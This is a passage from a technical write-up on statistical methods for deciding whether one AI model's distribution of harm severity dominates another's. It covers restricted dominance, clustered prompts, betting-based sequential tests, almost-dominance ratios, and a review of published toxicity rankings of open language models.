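To affirm dominance, the evaluator must reject the null hypothesis of non-dominance. Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed a test for this in 1994. The evaluator computes z at every threshold in a chosen range and takes the smallest value. If that value is above the usual one-sided cutoff of 1.645, the evaluator can affirm dominance over that range at the 5% level. Howes had proposed nearly the same test in 1993 for a fixed grid of thresholds, and graded harm scores have such a grid.

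The table applies this to the claim that D dominates A, treating the 10,000 responses from each model as independent. The second-order test compares the areas beyond each threshold instead of the heights of the curves. The last column gives the number of responses per model needed for 80% power, an 80% chance that the first-order test passes at that threshold if the rates in the table are correct.

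| Threshold | Responses above it, A / D | z, first order | z, second order | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 / 200 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 100 / 80 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 30 / 20 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 31,000 |
| 3 | 5 / 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 48,000 |

The smallest z is 1.1, so the evaluator can't conclude that D dominates A. The evaluator can't reject dominance either, because D's sample curve is nowhere above A's. The evaluator can say that A does not dominate D and that D's average harm is lower, since the z of 3.7 in the second-order column tests the averages. Either D dominates A or the curves cross at some higher severity.

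Second-order dominance is no easier to affirm here, because its last threshold compares the same five severity-4 responses with the same two. The normal approximation behind z is also too optimistic with so few events. It gives a p-value of 0.13 at this threshold, while an exact calculation gives 0.23. The exact value is the probability that D gives two or fewer of the seven severity-4 responses if each is equally likely to come from either model.

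The sample sizes come from the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [S_A(1 − S_A) + S_D(1 − S_D)] / (S_A − S_D)²,

where 0.842 is the normal quantile for 80% power. Passing all four thresholds together takes more data than passing the hardest one, and about 58,000 responses per model would be enough for an 80% chance. With 10,000, the chance of affirming D's dominance is somewhere between 5% and 30%, even though D really does dominate.

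The cutoff stays at 1.645 however many thresholds there are. If dominance is false, the true gap is zero or negative at one or more thresholds. The test passes at any such threshold at most about 5% of the time, so it can't pass at every threshold more often than that. Davidson and Duclos show that the hardest case for the test is when the two curves touch at exactly one point. The smallest z then follows a standard normal distribution in large samples.

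Davidson and Duclos use this case to make the test more reliable in small samples. Among all pairs of distributions whose curves touch somewhere, they find the pair that fits the data best, then simulate new samples from it to see how large the smallest z becomes by chance. For D and A, the best fit would give both models the same severity-4 rate, 3.5 in 10,000, and barely change the rest. They report that this bootstrap can make the error rates much more accurate than the normal approximation does.

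### Why the range may have to be restricted

On a continuous scale, no amount of data can establish dominance over the full range. If the most harmful response in the two samples came from A, then just below its score A's sample has one response above the threshold and D's has none, so the gap is 1/n. Its standard error is also about 1/n, and z is √(n/(n − 1)). With 100 or more responses, z is barely above 1, far below the required 1.645.

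A graded scale avoids this problem if enough responses fall in the top grade. Per-prompt risk and total harm over a year are continuous or nearly continuous, which means evaluators can usually affirm dominance for them only over a restricted range. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results*, a follow-up by Davidson, repeats this limitation and covers second-order dominance and correlated samples.

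Restricted dominance covers evaluators whose cost function is flat outside the range, because the gaps there don't affect their expected costs. Davidson and Duclos defend such a restriction for comparisons of poverty, citing the view that anyone below some survival income is destitute and their exact income no longer matters. The corresponding view about AI harm would be that beyond some severity, any further increase in harm doesn't matter. Few safety evaluators would accept that, so here the restriction reflects a lack of data rather than a moral judgement.

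The evaluator can choose the range in advance or report the widest range over which the test passes. Davidson and Duclos compare the second option to a confidence limit, because the range widens as the sample grows. At the 5% level, the range for D and A includes only the threshold at severity 0, so the evaluator can conclude only that D gives fewer responses with any harm. At the 10% level, the range would extend to severity 2 but not to severity 4. A report of restricted dominance should therefore state the upper end of the range as prominently as the result.

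### Prompts, seeds and pairs

Safety tests often run each prompt many times with different seeds, and responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other. If there are s responses per prompt and any two of them have correlation ρ, then n responses give about as much information as

n / [1 + (s − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. With 200 prompts, 50 seeds each and a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 responses are worth about 640. If these figures applied to D and A at severity 0, the z of 4.5 would fall to 1.1, and the evaluator could no longer affirm even that D gives fewer harmful responses.

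Adding seeds won't fix this, because 200 prompts with this correlation can never give more information than 667 independent responses. Cutting the seeds to 5 per prompt would reduce computation by 90% and still give as much information as 455 independent responses. Spending the original 10,000 runs on 2,000 prompts with 5 seeds each would raise that to about 4,500. More prompts and fewer seeds therefore make a better test of the pooled distribution, though not of per-prompt risk.

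The correlation can differ greatly between models and between severities. For a given threshold, it is the variance of per-prompt risk divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean risk. In the earlier example of repeated sampling, it is 0.09 for model E, whose risk is concentrated on a tenth of prompts, and zero for model F, which has the same risk on every prompt. Severe harm that only a few prompts can trigger will have a high correlation, so the effective sample is often smallest at the severities where events are rarest.

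All of this assumes that the claim is about all prompts of the kind tested, and that the 200 are a sample of them. If the claim covers only those 200 prompts, the only randomness comes from the seeds, and the responses are as informative as at least 10,000 independent ones.

The simplest way to handle nesting is to treat each prompt as one observation. For each threshold and prompt, the evaluator computes the share of A's responses that exceed the threshold and subtracts D's share. The evaluator then divides the mean difference over all prompts by its standard error. For a bootstrap, the evaluator draws whole prompts with replacement and keeps all the responses to each one. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, resample whole tasks this way to study leaderboards of average scores. The unit should be whatever the evaluator sampled independently, which for Angell and colleagues'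 rewordings is the original request.

Keeping prompts whole also keeps the models paired, which can make the test much more powerful. Suppose A and D each respond once to the same 10,000 prompts. Both exceed severity 1 on 60 prompts, only A does on another 40, and only D does on another 20. Prompts where the models agree add no noise to the difference, so z is about 20/√60, or 2.6, compared with 1.5 for independent samples. Pairing helps less when events are very rare. Even if A also reached severity 4 on both prompts where D did, the models would differ on only three prompts. If each model were equally likely to be the worse one on each of those prompts, A would be worse on all three with probability 12.5%.

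Xu and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap becomes unreliable when several models have nearly equal scores, because a tiny change in the data can change which one ranks first. They therefore draw fewer tasks in each resample, 268 instead of 500 in their main example, and rescale the results. The same precaution is sensible in dominance tests, because the threshold with the smallest or largest gap can also change when two gaps are nearly tied.

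### Comparing many models

Among five models there are 20 possible claims that one dominates another. If the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, at least one false claim becomes quite likely. With the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator tests each at 0.25%, which raises the cutoff for the smallest z from 1.645 to 2.81. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff.

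Neither method uses the fact that all the models responded to the same prompts. A bootstrap can use it by computing the gap between every pair of models at every threshold on each resample. The evaluator then finds a single margin, in standard errors, that covers the errors in all the gaps at once in 95% of resamples. A model dominates another if its curve is lower by more than this margin at every threshold, and two curves cross if each is lower than the other by more than the margin at some threshold.

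Choosing a winner and testing it on the same data also exaggerates its lead. In Xu and colleagues' data from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. They estimate that luck inflated that score by 0.9 percentage points, and they place 13 models in the leading tier. Across 14 benchmarks, the model that ranked first on half of the tasks did worse on the other half, and correcting for luck reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. For the same reason, the model with the lowest measured harm will look safer than it is. Testing the chosen model on new prompts avoids this.

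### When no severe response appears

As with per-prompt risk, finding no severity-4 responses in 10,000 is still consistent with a true rate of 3 in 10,000. B gave none and D gave two, so the samples provide almost no evidence that B is less likely than D to give such responses.

This bound also assumes that responses are independent. If none of 200 prompts produced a severity-4 response, up to 1.5% of all such prompts could still produce one every time, regardless of how many seeds the evaluator used.

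With samples of equal size, if one model gives no severity-4 responses, the other must give at least five for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. If neither gives any, the evaluator can't establish dominance at that severity threshold and can only report an upper bound on each model's rate, unless importance sampling can produce more of these rare responses.

### Testing by betting

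All the tests above assume that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. But evaluators often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. Each look is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance, so the true error rate can rise well above 5%.

Arnold and colleagues designed a test that remains valid however often the evaluator looks. Suppose someone claims that A dominates B, and a sceptic bets against it, starting with $1. For each new prompt, both models respond once. At a threshold t, the sceptic stakes a fraction λ of the money. If only A's response exceeds t, the stake doubles, and if only B's does, the sceptic loses it. If both or neither exceed t, nothing changes. Each round therefore multiplies the money by

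1 + λ·[1(H_A > t) − 1(H_B > t)],

where 1(…) is the indicator function, 1 for true and 0 for false.

If A dominates B, A's response is no more likely than B's to exceed t, so the sceptic can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject dominance at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20, without correcting for having checked after every prompt.

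The sceptic doesn't know where dominance fails, so the test splits the stake over all thresholds and moves it towards those where A has looked worse so far. The stake that makes the money grow fastest in the long run is

λ = (p − q)/(p + q),

where p is the probability that only A exceeds t and q is the probability that only B does. The test estimates both from earlier prompts and keeps λ below 1, so that one loss can't wipe out the sceptic. At severity 2 in the four-model table, with independent responses, the best λ is about 0.71. A sceptic who knew this and bet only on that threshold would need about 3,000 prompts to turn $1 into $20.

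In their main simulation, Arnold and colleagues compared this test with three classical ones, checking for a rejection after each new pair of outcomes. When the two distributions were identical, the error rates of the classical tests soon passed 5% and kept rising, while the betting test stayed within its limit. They then moved half of the lowest fifth of one distribution to zero, so that dominance failed in one direction. The betting test rejected after 117 pairs on average. The fastest classical test, which uses Linton, Maasoumi and Whang's subsampling, took 126 pairs, even though checking it repeatedly, which makes it invalid, gave it extra chances to reject. Other tests that allow continuous monitoring needed about 390 to 3,800 pairs.

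Another simulation started the test with thresholds in the wrong part of the scale. The version with fixed thresholds gained no evidence, while the versions that moved their bets did almost as well as when they started with good thresholds. The starting thresholds matter less for graded harm scores, where the test can cover every threshold from the beginning. But testing for differences in severe harm will usually take far more data than the main simulation needed. The gap in that simulation was as large as 10 percentage points, while D and A differ by only 0.03 points at the top of the scale.

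The two models' responses to a prompt can depend on each other, but different prompts must be independent, so running one prompt with 50 seeds doesn't count as 50 rounds. The evaluator can treat each prompt as one round and replace the two indicators with the shares of A's and B's responses that exceed t. The sceptic still can't expect to gain if A dominates. Arnold and colleagues also extend the test to second-order dominance. For harm scores, this requires an upper limit on severity, because otherwise the sceptic could lose more than the stake on one extreme response.

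Arnold and colleagues use the test to ask whether baseball batters do better on their third turn against the pitcher Blake Snell than on their first. Their data are 849 pairs of turns from 2016 to 2025, with five ranked outcomes from an out to a home run. The sceptic's money passed $10 after about 300 pairs and $100 after about 500, which is strong evidence against the claim that batters' third-turn results are never better. Harm grades are also ranked, so the method would apply to them directly.

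Affirming dominance by betting is harder. The sceptic now bets against the claim that dominance fails somewhere, and that claim can be true in very different situations. Arnold and colleagues give an example, restated here in terms of harm. Model Y's responses are 25% harmless, 50% mildly harmful and 25% severely harmful. Y doesn't dominate a model that is always mildly harmful, because Y is sometimes severely harmful. It also doesn't dominate a model that is harmless 40% of the time and severely harmful 60% of the time, because Y causes some harm more often. But picking one of those two models at random for each prompt gives a mixture that is 20% harmless, 50% mildly harmful and 30% severely harmful, and Y dominates it. A bet with no expected gain against either model has none against their mixture, so no single bet can detect every case of dominance.

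On a graded scale, a test can keep a separate account for each threshold and count only the smallest as evidence. This works if the true gap is positive at every threshold, and Arnold and colleagues prove that no other valid method gains evidence faster in the long run. On a continuous scale, they require confidence bands around the two curves to separate over a restricted range. The dominance and non-dominance nulls are easy to confuse. Arnold and colleagues point out that a published sequential test of the dominance null actually tests the non-dominance null, which makes rejection needlessly hard.

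For D and A, the severity 4 account is the slowest to reach $20. Even with the ideal stake and independent responses, it would take about 45,000 prompts, close to the 48,000 responses per model in the fixed-sample calculation.

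## What can be said when neither model dominates?

When two exceedance curves cross, an evaluator can still report where they cross and which priorities would lead someone to choose each model. In the four-model table, A gives 300 harmful responses in 10,000 and B gives 600. Both give 100 above severity 1. Above severity 2, A gives 30 and B gives 5, and only A gives any at severity 4. A is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants harmful responses to be rare, and B for someone who mainly fears severities 3 and 4.

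### The break-even cost ratio

We can say exactly how much more the severe harms must count before B is the better choice. Write d₁ for the increase in cost from severity 0 to 1, d₂ for the increase from 1 to 2, and so on. By the formula for expected cost, B's total cost over 10,000 responses minus A's is

300·d₁ + 0·d₂ − 25·d₃ − 5·d₄.

An evaluator prefers A when 25·d₃ + 5·d₄ is less than 300·d₁. Squaring and cubing severity both give d₁ = 1, so the threshold is 300 in each case. The sum is 160 for evaluators who square severity, so they prefer A, and 660 for those who cube it, so they prefer B.

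A single number, K, can summarise this condition. Suppose an evaluator's largest step is at most K times the smallest, m. Then 300·d₁ is at least 300m, and 25·d₃ + 5·d₄ is at most 30Km, so A's expected cost can't be higher than B's if K is 10 or less. A limit above 10 wouldn't guarantee this. For example, if d₁ = 1 and d₃ = d₄ = 11, then 300·d₁ is 300 and 25·d₃ + 5·d₄ is 330, so the evaluator would choose B.

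This break-even ratio is the area where A's curve is lower (300) divided by the area where it is higher (30), which is 10. Tarsney's condition for background noise uses the same ratio. For D and B, the ratio is 420 to 17, or about 25, so the case for D over B is stronger than the case for A over B.

Everyone whose harm weights stay within the ratio prefers A, but so do some people whose weights fall outside it. For example, if harm is proportional to severity raised to the power 2.3, the largest step in harm between adjacent severity levels is about 12 times the smallest, and A still has the lower expected harm.

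### Almost dominance

*Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) starts with a choice between a guaranteed dollar and a gamble that pays a million dollars with 99% probability and nothing otherwise. The gamble does not dominate the dollar because it can pay less, and a person who places no value on money beyond the first dollar would refuse it. Leshno and Levy doubt that any such investor exists and propose ignoring preferences this extreme.

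Their criterion, almost dominance, uses the violation ratio, which is the area between the curves where the claimed dominance fails, divided by the total area between them. One option almost dominates another if this ratio is at most a chosen limit ε, which must be below 50%. The ratio is about one in 100 million for the million-dollar gamble and 30/330, or 9.1%, for A and B. At a limit of 10%, A therefore almost dominates B, even though A reaches severity 3 or 4 six times as often as B.

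Almost dominance and the break-even cost ratio are two forms of one statement. Leshno and Levy's theorem, restated for harm, is that A almost dominates B at limit ε exactly when A has no higher an expected cost for every evaluator whose largest step is at most

1/ε − 1

times the smallest. A limit of 1/11 corresponds to a ratio of 10, and a limit of 10% to a ratio of 9. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, confirm this theorem for first-order dominance, although they found an error in its second-order counterpart.

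The violation ratio is also closely tied to the average. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, write it as

½ · (1 − difference in averages / total area between the curves).

For A and B, this is ½ · (1 − 270/330), or 1/11 again. The ratio is below 50% exactly when A's average is lower, so an evaluator who accepts any ratio below 50% is only comparing averages. Under a stricter limit, A must have both a lower average and a small enough violation.

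Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, instead divide the violation by the compensating area, which gives 0.1 for A and B. They show that small changes in the distributions change this number only slightly. If A's distribution shifts by an average of 0.001 per response, for example because ten more responses in 10,000 score 3 instead of 2, the number rises to at most 0.133 and the break-even ratio falls from 10 to no less than 7.5. By contrast, they cite a proof that an arbitrarily small change can destroy strict dominance for bounded quantities.

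Almost dominance also ranks A and B on total harm over a million independent uses, where strict dominance fails only because of outcomes too unlikely for anyone to ever see. The violation ratio of those totals is practically zero, so A almost dominates B at any limit an evaluator would choose. Leshno and Levy make a similar argument about stocks and bonds. In their example, stocks never strictly dominate bonds however long the investor holds them, but the violation ratio shrinks as the holding period grows.

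### Which evaluators does the limit exclude?

Leshno and Levy call the remaining decision makers "most" without having counted them, and they say the limit is subjective. They suggest setting it by offering people two gambles, raising the top prize of one until 95% choose it, and computing the violation ratio at that point. This experiment would be harder to run for harms from AI, but asking people whether they would accept one more set of weapon instructions in return for 10,000 fewer rude replies would at least show how widely their ratios vary.

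The main objection to using almost dominance for safety is that it may exclude the people whose judgement matters. The excluded investor doesn't care about any money beyond one dollar, but a safety evaluator could be excluded just for thinking that the step from moderate to serious harm is 20 times as bad as the step from none to mild. If severity 1 is an insult and severity 4 is usable help with a mass-casualty attack, a ratio in the thousands seems more reasonable than a ratio of 9.

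Almost dominance excludes a common measure of safety, the share of responses at severity 3 or above. This measure gives positive weight to the step up to severity 3 and zero to every other step, so the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is infinite and exceeds any finite limit the rule sets. B is safer on this measure, with 5 such responses to the other model's 30.

The numbering of the grades can reverse the verdict. Suppose the evaluator numbers the five grades 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The area where A's curve is lower is still 300, but the area where it is higher is now 25 × 90 + 5 × 900, or 6,750. B now almost dominates A, with a violation ratio of 4.3%. A developer could therefore publish "A almost dominates B at 10%" and a critic "B almost dominates A at 5%" from the same 20,000 judgements.

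Defenders can reply that an evaluator has to exclude some preferences to decide anything. Suppose a new model is harmless except for one severity-4 response in a million. It does not dominate B, which causes some harm in 6% of responses but never reaches severity 4. The break-even ratio is about 70,000, so every evaluator whose largest step between adjacent severity levels is less than about 70,000 times the smallest would choose the new model. It would be hard to defend leaving the two models unranked because some of the remaining evaluators might prefer B.

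This reply justifies having a limit, but not specifically 10%. If a developer publishes the break-even ratio, readers can make that choice themselves by comparing a ratio of 10 or 70,000 with their own view of the harms. Publishing the full condition also helps, because the ratio treats all steps alike. In A and B's condition, 25·d₃ + 5·d₄ < 300·d₁, the step from 2 to 3 counts five times as much as the step from 3 to 4.

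### Almost dominance in second order

Second-order dominance already leaves out evaluators who consider mild harms disproportionately important. Leshno and Levy also relaxed it by measuring the gaps between the distributions themselves, but Tzeng and colleagues show with a counterexample that this doesn't work. One gamble pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, and another pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. Under Leshno and Levy's rule, the first gamble has a violation ratio of 20%, so every risk-averse person with sufficiently moderate preferences should prefer it. Tzeng and colleagues constructed preferences that meet these conditions but favor the second gamble.

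The correction measures the violation using the accumulated areas under the curves, which are what second-order dominance compares. For harm scores, the evaluator compares T_A(t) with T_B(t), each model's expected harm in excess of a threshold t, and also requires A to have the lower average. A's expected excess is smaller than B's for thresholds up to 0.9 and larger above that. The area between the two T curves is 121.5 below the crossing and 51.5 above it, so the violation ratio is 51.5/173, or about 30%.

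A therefore almost dominates B at a limit of 10% in first order but not in second. This can happen, even though strict first-order dominance always implies second-order dominance, because the two limits exclude different evaluators. The first-order rule limits how much the slope of the cost function varies. The corrected second-order rule limits how much its curvature varies, so it keeps evaluators who give almost no weight to very mild harm, as long as the slope of their cost function rises at a fairly steady rate, and some of these evaluators prefer B.

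*Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* offers a second-order rule that can exclude extremely risk-averse evaluators, which existing rules could not do. This may suit investment, where extreme caution means giving up most returns, but in a safety comparison it would exclude the evaluators who care most about the worst responses.

Nitsure and colleagues use a different second-order ratio for language models. They add up the scores in the worst share of responses, then square the gap between the two models' totals at every share from 0 to 100%. For A and B this gives a violation ratio of only 0.04%. A's total is higher for every share below 3.3%, but from 6% onwards, which is 94% of the range, the gap equals the full difference in averages. When most responses are harmless, as in most safety tests, this ratio adds little to knowing which average is lower.

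### Testing the violation ratio

Almost dominance, like restricted dominance, lets an evaluator affirm a result on a continuous scale. It tolerates a small violation anywhere in the range, whereas restricted dominance leaves part of the range out. The evaluator tests the null hypothesis that the violation ratio is at or above the limit, and rejecting it affirms almost dominance.

del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017), in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, built such a test around squared gaps. Their method matches the two models' responses by rank, worst with worst, and squares the difference in each pair. The violation ratio is the share of the total that comes from pairs where the supposedly safer model scored worse. For A and B, this again gives 30/330, because no matched pair differs by more than one grade. If the scale went further and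 A's five worst responses scored 13 instead of 4, the ratio of areas would be 20% and the squared ratio 64%.

The extra weight on large gaps is attractive for safety, but it makes the verdicts inconsistent. Müller and Wiesel give an example that we can restate as two successive model updates. Each update makes the worst 1% of responses one unit worse and another 10% one unit better, with a different 10% improving each time. The squared ratio is 1/11 for each update, below a limit of 10%. Across both updates, 20% of responses are one unit better, but the worst 1% are two units worse, which counts four times as much as one unit when squared. The ratio rises to 1/6. So the second version almost dominates the first and the third almost dominates the second, but the third doesn't almost dominate the first. With ordinary areas, the ratio across both updates stays at 1/11, and Müller and Wiesel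 prove that this kind of inconsistency can't arise.

Consistency also has a drawback, because it can let harm to the worst responses accumulate. After nine such updates, each improving a different tenth of the responses, the worst 1% is nine units worse. The ratio of areas is still 1/11 (about 9%), so a developer using it would approve the whole series, while the squared ratio has risen to 47%.

To run del Barrio and colleagues' test, the evaluator computes the ratio in the samples, estimates its standard error (for instance by bootstrapping), and adds 1.645 standard errors to the ratio. If the result is below the limit, the evaluator can affirm almost dominance at the 5% level. In simulations with normal distributions, a true ratio of 1% and 1,000 observations from each distribution, the test affirmed a ratio below 5% in 93% of cases when one standard deviation was 1.5 times the other. When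 it was only 1.1 times the other, the distributions were much closer together and the test affirmed this in only 10% of cases. With 100 observations from each distribution, the rate of false affirmations reached 18% in one setting, well above the nominal 5%.

Nitsure and colleagues applied the test to language models and derived a second-order version of it. They credit the rejection rule to del Barrio and colleagues and to Ulmer and colleagues (2022). They note that it is difficult to fix one limit that ranks many models consistently, so they also rank models by comparing their violation ratios with each other. The normal approximation has a proof only for scores that vary continuously over a bounded range, so the proof doesn't cover a judge who gives whole grades from 0 to 4.

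Baíllo and colleagues' tests cover more cases. They use areas instead of squares and can check whether the ratio is below a limit, above it or different from it. The evaluator resamples both sets of responses, say 2,000 times, and recomputes the ratio each time. The 95th percentile of these values is the smallest limit at which the evaluator can conclude almost dominance from the data.

This simple version fails if the two true curves coincide over part of the scale, as A's and B's do between severities 1 and 2. Noise there can only increase the total area between the curves, and the ordinary bootstrap estimates that increase incorrectly. Baíllo and colleagues therefore treat any sample gap below a small tolerance as a tie and handle the noise in that region separately. For second-order comparisons, they also require a bounded scale or equal averages, because otherwise the total area can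 be infinite.

The smallest limit that can be affirmed may be far above the estimated violation ratio. In their wage data on 15,349 full-time workers in Spain aged 20 to 29, men's hourly wages almost dominated women's, with an estimated ratio of about 0.07%, but the smallest limit they could affirm from the data was 4.7%. Their simulations confirmed that crossings in a sparse tail need especially large samples, and severe harm is usually in such a tail. For A and B with 10,000 independent responses each, a rough normal approximation gives an upper limit of about 13%. Affirming a limit of 10% would take several hundred thousand responses per model, because the true ratio of 9.1% is so close to it.

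### Weighting the worst responses

Spectral risk measures, which come from finance, avoid unranked pairs by giving each model one number. The evaluator sorts the responses from worst to best and takes a weighted average of their harm scores, in which worse responses never have less weight than better ones. If q(r) is the harm score at share r from the top and w(r) is the weight there, the measure is

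M = ∫₀¹ w(r) q(r) dr,

where w never increases with r and its integral is 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Equal weights on the worst share s and none elsewhere give the worst-share average.

Every such weighting is a mixture of worst-share averages, so if one model dominates another in second order, no spectral measure ranks the dominant model as more harmful. When neither dominates, the ranking can depend on the weights. A is one grade worse than B in the worst 0.3% of responses, one grade better between the 3% and 6% marks, and equal to B elsewhere. A therefore has the lower measure exactly when the total weight on the 3%–6% band exceeds that on the worst 0.3%. The band contains ten times as many responses, so B has the lower measure when the average weight per response in the worst 0.3% is more than ten times that in the band, which is the earlier break-even ratio applied to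 ranks instead of severities.

With weights w(r) = k(1 − r)^(k−1), the measure is the expected harm score of the worst of k responses drawn independently from the pooled distribution. By this measure, A is safer for every k up to 55, and B is safer from 56 onwards. An evaluator could also combine the ordinary average with the average of the worst 0.1%, in which case B is safer if the worst 0.1% has more than 2.6% of the weight.

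When an evaluator chooses weights by rank, how much a severe response counts depends on how many others the model gives, which is easy to overlook. The worst-0.1% average is 4 for a model with 10 severity-4 responses in 10,000, and still 4 for one with 1,000. Smoother weights have the same tendency, since each additional severe response ranks lower and counts for less. The evaluator is then treating the thousandth victim as mattering less than the tenth, which few people would accept.

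Rankings can also reverse when an evaluator combines two groups of prompts. Suppose a test has equally many English and French prompts, and two models are both harmless in French. In English, the first model has a harm score of 2 on 20% of prompts, the second has a score of 3 on 10%, and all their other scores are 0. The average of the worst 10% of English scores is 2 for the first model and 3 for the second, so the first looks safer. Over all prompts, the average of the worst 10% is 2 for the first model and 1.5 for the second, so the second looks safer. This reversal cannot happen if the evaluator assigns a fixed penalty to each response and compares the models' expected penalties.

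Spectral measures also depend on the spacing of the grades. For yes-or-no scores, they add nothing to a comparison of harmful rates, because the model with the higher rate never has the lower measure. The options give the following results for A and B, using grades numbered 0 to 4.

| Method | Result | Safer model | What the evaluator has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict dominance, first or second order | curves and areas both cross | no order | grade spacing, for second order only |
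| Break-even cost ratio | 10 | A, if the largest step is at most 10 times the smallest | nothing, if readers apply their own costs |
| Almost dominance, first order | violation ratio 9.1% | A at a limit of 10%, no order at 5% | limit and grade spacing |
| Squared ratio of del Barrio and colleagues | 9.1% | A at 10%, no order at 5% | limit and grade spacing |
| Corrected second-order rule of Tzeng and colleagues | 30% | no order at 10% | limit and grade spacing |
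| Second-order ratio of Nitsure and colleagues | 0.04% | A | limit and grade spacing |
| Ordinary average | 0.0435 and 0.0705 | A | grade spacing |
| Expected worst of 10 responses | 0.39 and 0.56 | A | weights and grade spacing |
| Expected worst of 100 responses | 1.89 and 1.68 | B | weights and grade spacing |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 3.50 and 2.50 | B | weights and grade spacing |

A wins more rows than B, but this is not evidence that A is safer, because several rows mostly reflect the average. Readers can reproduce the whole table from each model's four counts, one above each severity level. If a developer publishes these counts, readers can apply any of these methods with their own costs, limits and weights.

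## What has been found when dominance was applied to language models?

Machine learning researchers first used stochastic dominance to compare models' performance rather than the harm they do. Dror and colleagues introduced del Barrio and colleagues' test to deep learning in 2019, and Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen built a software package for it, *deep-significance*, in 2022. The 2024 paper by Nitsure and colleagues appears to be the first to apply dominance fully to harmful responses. The models it ranks are long out of date, but no later work has tested dominance on harm scores as thoroughly.

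### Toxic completions from five open models

Nitsure and colleagues took about 10,000 toxic openings and 10,000 non-toxic ones from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings for models to continue. They sampled ten completions of each opening at temperature 1 from five models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, MosaicML's MPT 30B and Falcon 40B. This gave about 200,000 completions per model. Perspective API, an automated text-rating service, scored every completion for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. Each completion was scored both alone and joined to its prompt, because a phrase like "and they deserve it" can seem harmless without the prompt that identifies "they".

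Each completion's six scores are then merged into one. Each score is replaced by its percentile on that metric among the completions from all five models, and the merged score, where higher is better, is the weighted geometric mean of the six percentiles.

Percentiles put different metrics on a common scale, but they also compress the tail. Suppose there is only one metric, and the completion at the 0.1st percentile is a death threat while the one at the 1st is an insult. Their merged scores differ by 0.9 points, less than a tenth of the gap between two unremarkable completions at the 50th and 60th percentiles. Second-order dominance depends on the spacing of the scores, so using percentiles removes much of the information about severity that the second-order test is meant to capture.

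### Ranking without a limit

The paper avoids choosing a limit for almost dominance by ranking the models relative to each other. For every pair, it computes ε_ij, the violation ratio (with squared gaps) of the claim that model i dominates model j. The two ratios for a pair add up to 1. Each of the k models then gets its average ratio against all the others,

ε_i = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} ε_ij,

and the model with the lowest average ranks first. A bootstrap with 1,000 resamples estimates the noise in the differences between these averages. After a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs, the final ranking counts how many significant wins each model has.

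The first-order version gives average ratios of 3% for D, 42% for A, 60% for C and 95% for B when applied to the exact probabilities in the four-model table. The relative method therefore ranks all six pairs, not just D above A, and its order matches that of the ordinary averages.

A model's rank can also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model 1 narrowly beats model 2, with ratios of 45% and 55% (lower is better), and a third model is added. If the ratios against the third model are 40% for model 1 and 10% for model 2, the averages become 42.5% and 32.5%, and model 2 moves ahead of model 1.

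### How the rankings changed with the prompts

These are the second-order rankings on the merged score, with 1 as the least toxic.

| Prompts and text scored | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, completion only | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Toxic, prompt and completion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic, completion only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
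| Non-toxic, prompt and completion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Both sets, completion only | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both sets, prompt and completion | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Including the prompt moves Llama 2 70B from fourth place to first on toxic prompts, and MPT from first to fourth. The paper concludes from the combined set that larger Llama models are more toxic. The order of the three Llama models fits that claim in four of the six rows, but in neither row for toxic prompts.

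The first-order rankings on the merged score match the second-order rankings in every row except the first, where Llama 2 7B and 13B change places, so using the second order barely affected the result. The tables don't include a ranking by average toxicity, so they can't show that dominance led to a different decision than an average would have.

The combined rows are strange because Falcon comes last on both sets of prompts separately, whichever text is scored, but second on the combined set when the prompt is included. Llama 2 70B also loses to Falcon on the combined set, despite beating it on each set separately. Nitsure and colleagues don't comment on this.

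The reversal could be an error in the tables, but squared violation ratios can also make a model win on two sets of prompts separately and lose on them combined. In a constructed example, models X and Y each answer two sets of nine prompts, and their harm scores, from 0 to 4, are matched by rank. On the first set, X scores 4 eight times and 0 once, while Y always scores 3. X is one grade worse in eight pairs and three grades better in one. The squared gaps total 8 against X and 9 in its favor, so its violation ratio is 8/17, or 47%, and it wins. On the second set, X scores 2 once, 1 seven times and 0 once, while Y scores 2 once and 1 eight times, so X dominates Y. When the sets are combined, matching by rank pairs the scores differently, and the gap of three grades disappears. X is now one grade worse in eight pairs and one grade better in four, so its ratio is 8/12, or 67%, and it loses.

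Strict dominance cannot reverse like this. If one model's exceedance curve is nowhere above another's on either set of prompts, it is also nowhere above the other's on the combined set. Because the relative ranking can reverse, an evaluator who uses it should publish separate results for each kind of prompt.

### Flan-T5 and the mean win rate

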